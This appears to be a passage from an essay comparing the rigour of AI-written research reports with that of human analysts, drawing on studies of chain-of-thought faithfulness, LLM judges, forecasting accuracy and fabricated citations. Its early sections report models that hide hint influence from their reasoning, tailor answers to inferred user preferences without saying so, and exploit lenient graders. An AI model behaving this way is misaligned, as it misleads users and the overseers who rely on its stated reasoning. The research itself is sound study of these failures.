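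Researchers look for such cases by adding a hint to a question and, when it changes the model's answer, checking whether the written steps mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, so these rates vary widely between models.

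Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't show users their models' raw chains of thought. Someone reading a commercial research report gets the answer and perhaps a summary of the steps, so they may miss even the acknowledgements the model wrote in its reasoning.

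*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to how research agents work, because some of the hints came from retrieved documents. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions people disagree on, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They put clues to the user's leanings either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails or browsing history. Some clues stated the preference outright, while others only implied it. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

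The models' answers followed the preference in 43–58% of cases, depending on how the clue arrived. In those cases, all 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. Across all cases, the share of answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed that gap in seven models and widened it in four.

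Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how likely it was that the answer had been tailored. Its AUC was 0.71–0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Showing it the chain of thought along with the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02. The study relied on language models to label the reasoning, and it measured whether the steps mention a decision, which doesn't prove that the decision caused the answer. Still, the written steps were least informative when material came through tools, which is how a research agent gets most of its material.

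Reading a model's steps closely may not show which ones affected its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting a model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, the model wrote twice that it was looking for an error. The first sentence changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the text were poor at identifying the important steps. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so larger models writing about foundries may behave differently.

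*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) also found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its reasoning was almost as similar as when its answers agreed. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer.

Changing the evidence is a better test than reading the steps. The director could remove the bank loan from the file and rerun the analysis several times. If the estimate stays at 70%, the loan probably didn't affect it, even though the report has a paragraph about it.

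### What persuades graders

Human graders make some of these weaknesses worse. Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. They also describe an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the model produced longer answers of lower quality.

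Apparent evidence can also persuade readers. One of Wen's evaluators accepted a wrong answer because its statistics seemed to support it, although the model had made them up. The argument's fluency and structure had also changed, so this case doesn't show how much of the effect came from the statistics. To isolate the effect of citations or formatting, an experiment would have to vary them while keeping the content fixed.

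Okada and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on LLM judges, which are language models used to grade work. They turned the standards of experienced security analysts into a checklist and used it to grade 40 real reports and 10 that a language model had written. They compared a simple judge, which received the report, the checklist items and a short instruction, with a guided judge, which also broke each item into specific things to confirm.

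With GPT-4.1, the two judges matched the order of the practitioners' ratings about equally well (rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.64), but the simple judge's ratings were too high. Its typical error was 1.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88 for the guided judge. A developer who looked only at the correlations would conclude that the simple judge was fine, even though it would pass many reports that an experienced analyst would send back.

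The researchers then damaged good reports while preserving their structure and style. For one type of damage, they kept the facts and the conclusion, removed the assumptions and reasons that connected them, and made the wording more definite. Of 44 damaged reports, the simple judge clearly identified the defect in 16, partly identified it in 15 and missed it in 13. The guided judge clearly identified it in 29, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6.

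One report described the devices involved and their known vulnerabilities, then concluded that the alert was harmless without explaining what had triggered it. The simple judge found the explanation sufficient because the report covered the devices and vulnerabilities. Quick reports benefit from this kind of lenient grading, which checks whether the expected items are present but not whether they support the conclusion.

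Okada and colleagues designed the guided judge, created the defects and decided which comments correctly identified them, so the improvement might be smaller in an independent test. Their result for the simple judge is still a warning for anyone who uses LLM judges to compare reports or to provide the reward in training. Human graders who see only the finished product, as in many blind comparisons of professional work, could make similar mistakes.

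### How many claims does a reader need to check?

A reader can escape these biases by opening the sources, but a few spot checks provide less protection than one might expect. Suppose a report on the foundry makes 40 claims, and the cited sources fail to support 10 of them. The director picks two claims at random. The chance that the first is sound is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the remaining 39 are sound, so the chance of finding no fault is

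(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each with its own reference, and 10 of the references are bad. A director who checks two claims at random will find no bad reference about 56% of the time (30/40 × 29/39), and will conclude that the references are fine. If the director checks ten claims, the chance of finding no bad reference falls to about 3.5%.

This assumes that the director recognises every unsupported claim on opening the source, which is optimistic because a source may be about the right company but the wrong year. The table also shows what happens if the director spots only half of the faulty claims checked, and if the report has only two faulty claims.

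| Claims checked, out of 40 | No fault found: 10 unsupported, reader spots all | No fault found: 10 unsupported, reader spots half | No fault found: 2 unsupported, reader spots all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 76% | 90% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% | 76% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 24% | 56% |

Ten random checks will usually reveal that a report is generally careless, but they can easily miss one or two bad claims. If the whole conclusion depends on the claim about the bank loan, ten random checks will miss it 75% of the time, so the director should check that claim first and use random checks for the rest. Even checking every claim in the report won't reveal a document that the analyst never looked for.

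### Training on answers that someone can check

Defenders of AI analysis can reply that developers no longer train models on approval alone. Developers can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, so they can reward a model for being right without asking anyone whether its answer looks right. Quanta Magazine reports that such signals could help explain models' steady improvement in mathematics and programming. Agents also often work inside ordinary software that checks their output.

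Some direct evidence supports this reply. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of on an imitation of human ratings, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The gain that Chandna and colleagues found after supplying the full passages also supports it, because a model benefits more from getting the answer right when the grader can consult the source.

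Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make the stated reasoning faithful. According to Young, earlier work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found that this kind of training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Developers can try to reward faithfulness separately. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a reward based on scrambled reasoning steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness. Its faithfulness test adds a hint for a wrong answer to questions that a model answers correctly, so it also needs an answer key.

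Most analysis can only be partly checked against known answers. A developer could train a model on thousands of past companies and score its forecasts against which of them failed. This should make the model's probabilities more accurate, but it would reward a good guess based on the industry's failure rate as readily as a careful reading of the accounts. For a new kind of question, there may be few past cases to learn from, and the outcome may not be known for years.

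Training a model to check its sources would work in more cases, because a grader can compare a claim with a document long before anyone knows whether the foundry has survived. It should reduce invented filings and misquoted figures, which are among the worst faults in a quick report. But rewarding supported claims could also encourage a model to make only safe, trivial ones. The model also wouldn't learn that it should have phoned the foundry's other customers, or how to weigh a late delivery against a healthy order book. Someone would have to grade those choices by judgement, and the grader's blind spots would again become part of the training.

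## How rigorous are experienced human analysts?

Studies of professionals working without AI show that many read little, miss important evidence and reach different answers from the same data. They are less careful than the human expert that critics of AI reports usually have in mind as the alternative. But some professionals forecast very well.

### Too much to read

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched ten professional intelligence analysts with 7 to 30 years' experience investigate why the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996 and what the consequences were. The subject was close to the analysts' fields but outside their immediate expertise. They worked in sessions of three to four hours with a keyword search tool and about 2,000 documents, nine of which the researchers considered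 especially informative. Each analyst thought aloud while working and then gave a spoken briefing. The researchers left out two analysts, one who investigated the wrong satellite failure and one who wouldn't finish without a printer.

The other eight narrowed their searches to between 22 and 419 results, opened 4 to 29 documents and relied heavily on one to four. All of them missed some of the nine best documents without realising it. Four analysts based their briefings on at least one of the nine, and none of these four said anything inaccurate. They worked for 78 minutes on average and read 22 documents. The other four worked for 32 minutes and read seven, and three of them made a total of six inaccurate statements. Both groups averaged about 11 years of experience.

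Patterson and colleagues think that persistence best explains the difference. Their study can't prove this, because it had eight participants who chose when to stop, but the explanation fits what some of them said. The analyst with the most errors stopped after seven documents, expecting from the remaining titles that nobody would disagree.

The errors came from assumptions, inaccurate reports and outdated information. One analyst assumed that insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but nobody could insure these. Another repeated a reporter's convincing but wrong account of why the rocket had swivelled, apparently without noticing that a later document contradicted it. The same analyst said the satellite programme was over. A project scientist had said so just after the explosion, but seven months later there were reports that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Checking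 a second source would probably catch the first two kinds of error, but not the third if both sources are old.

The analysts knew how to check facts against independent sources, and some normally printed documents and highlighted them. They used few of these methods in the study, and said they also dropped them at work when busy. A professional's report may rest on a handful of convenient documents, just as critics rightly say a quick AI report may.

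### Two very different records of forecasting

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is a standard source for the claim that experts predict badly. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) summarises its results. Political experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best did much worse than the better statistical models. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes. These experts were "foxes", Isaiah Berlin's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big one. Experts tended to be overconfident, and more experience didn't make them more accurate.

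Mandel and Barnes found a much better record in a Canadian government intelligence unit. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, and two outside experts determined what had happened. The forecast was on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

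The average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. It breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The first number is the score from giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The second is the improvement from distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, and the third is the penalty for probabilities that didn't match how often events occurred. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance (0.182 divided by 0.240). Most of the penalty came from underconfidence. For example, the researchers' correction would turn a forecast of 75% into 90%.

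The two studies are hard to compare. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in aggregate, whereas the Canadians had to defend theirs to managers and usually consulted other experts and officials. The Canadian figures therefore reflect the performance of an organisation more than that of the 15 individuals.

The Canadians also chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts sound easy, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. A follow-up with 2,013 scorable forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for easy topics being the main explanation for their accuracy. The first study also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

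I would expect a lone consultant to perform more like Tetlock's experts than like the Canadian unit, though neither study tested one.

### Choices that a finished report hides

Analysts can also disagree when they have the same evidence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 61 analysts in 29 teams used the same dataset to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The dataset covered 2,053 players and every referee they had encountered in their professional careers. Most of the analysts had doctorates, and the teams commented on one another's methods before submitting final results.

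The teams reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin and players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds were 31% higher for players with very dark skin. The 29 estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, but 24 were between 1 and 1.5, and the two highest were very uncertain. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

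The question left many choices to the teams, which used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or age. It was also ambiguous. A team measuring the overall difference in red cards needed few controls, but a team looking for referee bias had to account for the possibility that defenders foul more than strikers. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither statistical expertise nor other analysts' ratings of the methods explained the spread in results.

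Any of the 29 teams could have written a clear, well-organised report, but its readers would have seen only one estimate. Even with a full description of the method, they wouldn't have known that another reasonable choice of controls could make the effect insignificant. Two estimates for the foundry could also differ only because the analysts defined "fail" differently.

A much larger project suggests that the football result was not a fluke. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of claims from 100 published studies. Only 34% gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts who rated their own expertise more highly were no more likely to match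 the original result. The analysts knew the original conclusions, which could have made them more likely to agree or to look for something different.

### A technique that made the work look better

Intelligence services have tried to make analysts more rigorous by teaching them structured techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists hypotheses in the columns of a table and evidence in the rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

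Because ACH ignores positive ratings, it can favour the explanation with less support. Suppose four facts strongly suggest that the foundry is running out of cash (+2 each) and one counts strongly against it (−2). The same facts' ratings for the rival explanation, that a new owner pays late as a matter of policy, are 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the new owner's policy as more likely, because −1 is better than −2. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) use the same ratings to criticise the method and note that an official US handbook calls ACH highly effective without citing any evidence.

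*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised test with 50 analysts from a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half received a half-day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke. The correct answer by Bayes' theorem was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

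| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group did much more of what reviewers look for, but was barely more likely to choose the right tribe. Anyone who judged only the worksheets would probably have called that group more rigorous.

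Multiplying the probabilities of the 12 clues shows that the man fitted the Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda. But the Acanda made up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%, so he was much more likely to be Conda than Acanda. ACH has no step for such base rates, and most of the analysts who used it ignored them.

Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The ACH group was better at judging how useful the clues were, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

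The experiment used a puzzle that gave the analysts all the evidence and every hypothesis. ACH might help more when analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and more experienced analysts might use it better. But according to Dhami and colleagues' summary of an earlier test with 24 people, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, ACH reduced bias among people with no analytic experience but not among experienced analysts, partly because the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with.

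### What experience adds

Years of service are a weak guide to rigour. The senior Canadian analysts were better than the junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.951 against 0.909, but they may have had different topics to forecast. In a forecasting tournament with 743 participants, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that accuracy was related to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in teams. Experienced professionals may have more of some of these, but a client can't assume that they do.

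The clearest advantage I can find for experienced analysts is that they know how data come about. The football dataset listed each player's club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards came from whole careers. Controlling for club could therefore attribute a card to a club that the player joined years later. An analyst who knows that footballers change clubs has a reason to check when the club was recorded. The leader of one analysis team noticed that the club and league variables might explain why some teams had found no significant effect, and a debate followed about whether anyone should use them. The organisers asked ten teams to rerun their analyses without them.

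Knowledge of sources helped in the Ariane study too. One analyst noticed the two conflicting accounts of the swivelling rocket and chose the correct one, because it was more recent, came from a more authoritative source and wasn't a translation. Patterson and colleagues say they would not expect novices to have this skill.

Professionals can also talk to people and obtain unpublished material. The Canadian analysts consulted officials, and many had worked or travelled in the countries they covered. This access and experience probably helped, but nobody has compared their forecasts with and without it. In the foundry example, a credit analyst who knows the bank's lending manager may learn that the loan is likely to be extended, which no search of public documents would reveal.

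There is weaker evidence that experienced analysts recognise when information is missing. One analyst in the Ariane study expected the rocket to have carried a payload and searched until they found out from the documents what it was. Many said from experience that early reports lacked information that came out later, but few looked for updates when working to a deadline.

Accountability might make professionals more careful. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and officials explains part of the Canadian analysts' record, and cite laboratory studies in which accountability reduced overconfidence and made people process information more deeply. Accountability may also make analysts underconfident, since the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policy. The study had no comparison group without accountability,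 so this explanation remains a guess.

### What a fair comparison would require

An AI report on the foundry should be compared with one by the credit analyst the director would have hired, not with one by an imaginary analyst who scores highly on all eight attributes of rigour. Students and online volunteers are too weak a comparison, and a national intelligence unit is too strong unless the client has one.

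Both sides should have the same deadline and the same question, worded precisely enough that they can't reasonably interpret it differently. Equal working hours would make little sense, because an agent can open documents far faster than a person. But the experimenter should record how long the people worked, since what a professional produces in half an hour is little evidence of what the same person could do in a day.

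Giving a language model and a human analyst the same documents tests which one analyses them better. But clients also pay for the analyst's phone calls and contacts, so a second test should let each use whatever they normally have. If the human wins only the second test, the advantage comes from access to more information.

One expert's answer shouldn't be the standard for judging an AI system when experts disagree. An AI system that estimated an odds ratio of 1.10 from the football data would differ from the median team but fall well within the range of the human teams' estimates. A fair test needs several professionals and several runs of the AI system.

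The Ariane study is a good model for the scoring. The researchers knew which documents were best, recorded what each analyst opened, and coded each briefing on 20 topics as accurate, vague, inaccurate or silent. The two fullest briefings covered 15 topics, and one of them contained three inaccurate statements. Five of the eight analysts said nothing inaccurate, but one of those five omitted 13 topics. An AI briefing that covered 15 topics with one error would be more complete than most of the analysts' briefings but less accurate than five of them. Whether it was better would depend on how much the missing topics and the error mattered to the client's decision.

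## Do AI reports rest on the evidence they present?

The link between a report and its evidence can fail in three ways. The report can cite a source that doesn't exist, as the foundry report would if it cited an invented court filing. It can cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. For example, it might say the foundry's cash fell by 40% and cite accounts that show a fall of 14%. The report can also miss evidence, even if every claim matches its reference, as it would if the analyst never found the bank loan.

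Missing evidence is the hardest of these to measure, because someone needs an independent record of what there was to find.

### Situation reports on five disasters

Humanitarian agencies issue situation reports during a disaster so that relief teams know what has happened and who needs help. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 of these reports with 261 written by language models. The reports covered Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, the Kerala floods in 2018 and Cyclone Idai in 2019.

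The professional reports came from the UN's humanitarian office, the Red Cross federation, UNICEF and similar organisations. Two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, wrote the machine reports at the end of August 2026. For each machine report, a model read up to 400 English-language tweets from a single day of the disaster and received either a general instruction or a list of the items that professional reports usually contain.

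Kumar drew up the list from the 56 professional reports on Idai, with help from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its 15 items include casualties, displacement, funding, obstacles to access, and details of the report itself, such as its date and issuing organisation. An LLM judge scored each item 1 if the report covered it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The completeness score is the average, so a report that covered ten items fully, three partly and two not at all would score about 0.77.

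On Idai, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.827 and the professionals averaged 0.821. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). The other three judges all scored the professionals higher than the best machine reports, with GPT-5.6 Luna giving them 0.845 and 0.819 respectively.

The judges also saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off the end of 56 of the 100 professional reports on Idai, Irma and Maria. When Kumar had Gemini read 12 of those 56 in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine reports' lead.

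The machine reports therefore covered roughly the same topics as the professional ones on Idai, and perhaps slightly fewer. But a report can cover casualties yet give few of the numbers a relief team needs. Kumar compared the figures in the machine reports with those in official reports from the same day. The machine reports contained 11.0% of the official figures on Idai, 5.4% on Irma and 8.9% on Maria. They contained a larger share of the figures on deaths, injuries and missing people, with 33% on Idai, 52% on Irma and 12.5% on Maria.

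The main reason is that most official figures never appeared in the tweets. Software found only 14–20% of them in the day's posts, and that is too high because the same number can refer to different things. Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, and only four were genuine. Of 50 figures that the software had marked as absent, five were in the tweets. Correcting for both kinds of error suggests that the tweets contained about 11% of the official figures, though this is a rough estimate from small samples.

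The machine reports' 5–11% also comes from exact matching and probably includes some coincidences, so the study can't show how much of the available evidence the models missed. But even a perfect model couldn't have found the other nine-tenths in those tweets. The models seem to have stayed close to what they read, since 85–90% of the figures in their reports matched a number in the day's tweets. Kumar checked 25 of these matches and found that 24 were genuine.

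Much of the gap therefore comes from access rather than reasoning. Aid agencies can draw on field assessments and official counts, while the models had social media. A fair test would give both sides the same documents and let the models use their normal tools. This comparison did neither, and an agent with web access could have opened the official reports.

The professional reports were also better at stating their provenance, meaning their date, issuing organisation, number in the series and authority. They scored 0.20 to 0.46 higher on the scale from 0 to 1 in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because tweets can't supply an issuing organisation and a model shouldn't make one up. But a coordinator who reads that 200 people have died needs to know whether the count is from this morning or last week.

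The standard automatic scores did little to identify the more complete reports. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a text shares in the same order with a reference text, had no significant relation to completeness. BERTScore, which compares meaning, tended to be lower for the more complete reports (correlations of about −0.45), partly because those reports were longer. Yet a competition for systems that write situation reports ranks its entrants partly by BERTScore. Gemini's ratings of the reports' general quality, out of ten, rose with completeness on Idai and fell with it on Irma and Maria, but none of these correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Kumar didn't test the scores against the accuracy of the figures.

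The completeness scores have several weaknesses. Only Kumar checked the LLM judges, using 100 items from Idai, and agreed with Gemini on 91. Using the Idai reports to make the list may favour the professionals on Idai, and using DeepSeek V4 Pro to help make it may favour that model's own reports. Both models that wrote reports came from the same company, and the tweets were a small labelled sample of a much larger stream. The finding about official figures is more solid because it doesn't depend on the list or an LLM judge.

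### Unsupported claims when the evidence is in hand

In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the records from two Android phones, so poor access can't explain the errors in the models' reports. The researchers told the models to use only these records, cite their evidence and avoid unsupported interpretation. One set of records came from a public dataset and the other from a phone that one of the researchers owned. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-235B each wrote one report on each phone in July 2026.

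The researchers divided the six reports into 612 claims and compared each claim with the records. The records supported 424 claims, contradicted four and gave too little support for 163. Another four claims were overstated or incomplete, and 17 had no factual content to check. The models often reported findings that the technical records couldn't establish. A file on a phone, for example, doesn't show who created it or why.

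All three models reported all 27 facts that the researchers considered reportable in the public dataset, but the share of claims with valid citations varied widely. Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one (89%), Qwen for 145 of 189 (77%) and Llama for none of 135. A citation could be invalid simply because its format or identifier was wrong, so Llama didn't necessarily make everything up, but an investigator would still have had to trace all 135 claims by hand.

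The second phone was a deliberate stress test. Human reviewers had decided that none of its 65 records justified a finding, so a correct report would have said there were no findings. The models still made 65 claims, 38 of them unsupported. On the public dataset alone, 125 of 547 claims (23%) were unsupported.

We can learn little from these rates about the best current systems, because the models were small or old and each wrote only one report per phone. The researchers also labelled the claims themselves, and their first and second assessments agreed on only 81% of them. They didn't score any reports by human examiners, who may also read too much into a file. Still, the study shows that a report can cover all the important facts and also make many claims that the evidence doesn't support.

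### What a summary leaves out

An AI system can also find the right document but lose some of its content before reaching a conclusion. Agents often summarise long documents and then reason from the summaries. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects investment advice, using 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

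GPT-5.4 mini reduced each document to bullet points, at about 4% of the original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad, which amounts to advice to buy, hold or sell. Each did this from the original document and from the summary.

The advice changed in 31.5% of cases for the filings and 24.9% for the calls. Models can also change their answers from one run to the next, so the researchers had them read the original again without a summary. The advice then changed in 7.0% and 5.7% of cases. Randomness of that size would account for less than a quarter of the changes. The count includes smaller changes, such as from hold to buy, although *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026), a commentary for investors, describes the changes as flips between buying and selling.

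Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to missing context. They split the documents into single facts and separated the headline results from the caveats, comparisons and offsetting news that help a reader interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the advice, the original advice returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16–19%.

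A summary of the foundry's accounts might include the fact that cash had fallen by a third but omit a note that a large customer paid its bill a week later. Each bullet point would be true, so checking the citations would not reveal the omission. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to keep the caveats and comparisons reduced the changes for filings from 31.5% to 21.2%, but made little difference for the calls, where the ordinary summaries had already kept most of the context.

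Nobody knows whether the advice from the full document was right, so a change of advice isn't necessarily a mistake. The study used lightweight, cheap models and included no human analysts. A director who asks an assistant for a one-page summary of a long filing runs the same kind of risk, and the study doesn't show whether that summary would be safer than a model's.

### Invented sources

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page review of an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. It had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars for the work. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review attributed a nonexistent book to one of his colleagues. He had never heard of the book, and it seemed to be outside her field.

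The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Rudge had found up to 20 errors, including references to non-existent research and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, although Deloitte didn't say that the model had caused the errors.

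The government department said that the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. But Rudge told The Guardian that the new version had replaced single invented references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source. If he is right, correcting the references didn't improve the analysis, because an analyst who looks for a source after writing a claim will tend to find one that agrees.

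GPT-4o dates from 2024, and systems that look things up have since come to invent sources much less often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's research agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 3.5% for OpenAI's research agent.

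When researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's share, for instance, fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Such tools are cheap, so many dead links in a new report suggest that nobody used one.

Models that cite from memory have a more mixed record. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections of law it cited from memory, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Several small models invented 2–24% of their citations even with a search tool, because they seldom or never used it.

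Results are much worse for medical papers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. Across all 26 models, 55% of the responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find. The five models released in 2026 did better, at 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21% of the references it did give were fabricated.

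The models in the Thai test were newer than those in the medical one, which may explain part of the difference. The task may also matter, since a section of a well-known law appears in many documents, while a single medical paper may appear in few. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also cites a study in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

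The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest where a model can search or already has the sources. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 models chose references from a list of papers, and no model invented more than 1.2% of its references. Five, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented none.

Invented references have become more common in print. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented citations in 2025. More authors now write with AI, and some of them probably use weak models or turn off search, so the number of invented references can rise even as the best systems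 improve.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 14 models. The agents wrote research reports using web search, and an LLM judge compared each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model.

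Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. More searching also seemed to lower scores. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. They suspect the models struggled to keep so many sources apart. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

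The method may exaggerate the problem. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts, a small number for a comparison of 14 models.

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) found a lower rate among agents that searched biomedical databases. Of their 4,863 citations, 99.3% led to a real paper. Two LLM judges rated 15.9% and 10.6% of the real papers as not supporting the claim. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective but gave the identifier of a study about eyes. The identifier worked, so a reader who checked no further would trust the claim, but no reader could verify it from the cited study.

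Correct AI answers often lack good sources in fields other than medicine, too. Klement reports that The New York Times tested the AI answers that appear above Google's search results. With Gemini 3, 91% of the answers were accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones had no source or the wrong one.

In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 45.2% of 5,140 citations were to real laws that didn't support the claim, while only 1.6% were to laws that don't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4, so a better model helps a great deal. AI agents make the same kind of mistake with numbers when they write research papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that about four in five unsupported numbers in such papers were real values from the wrong experiment, measurement or run.

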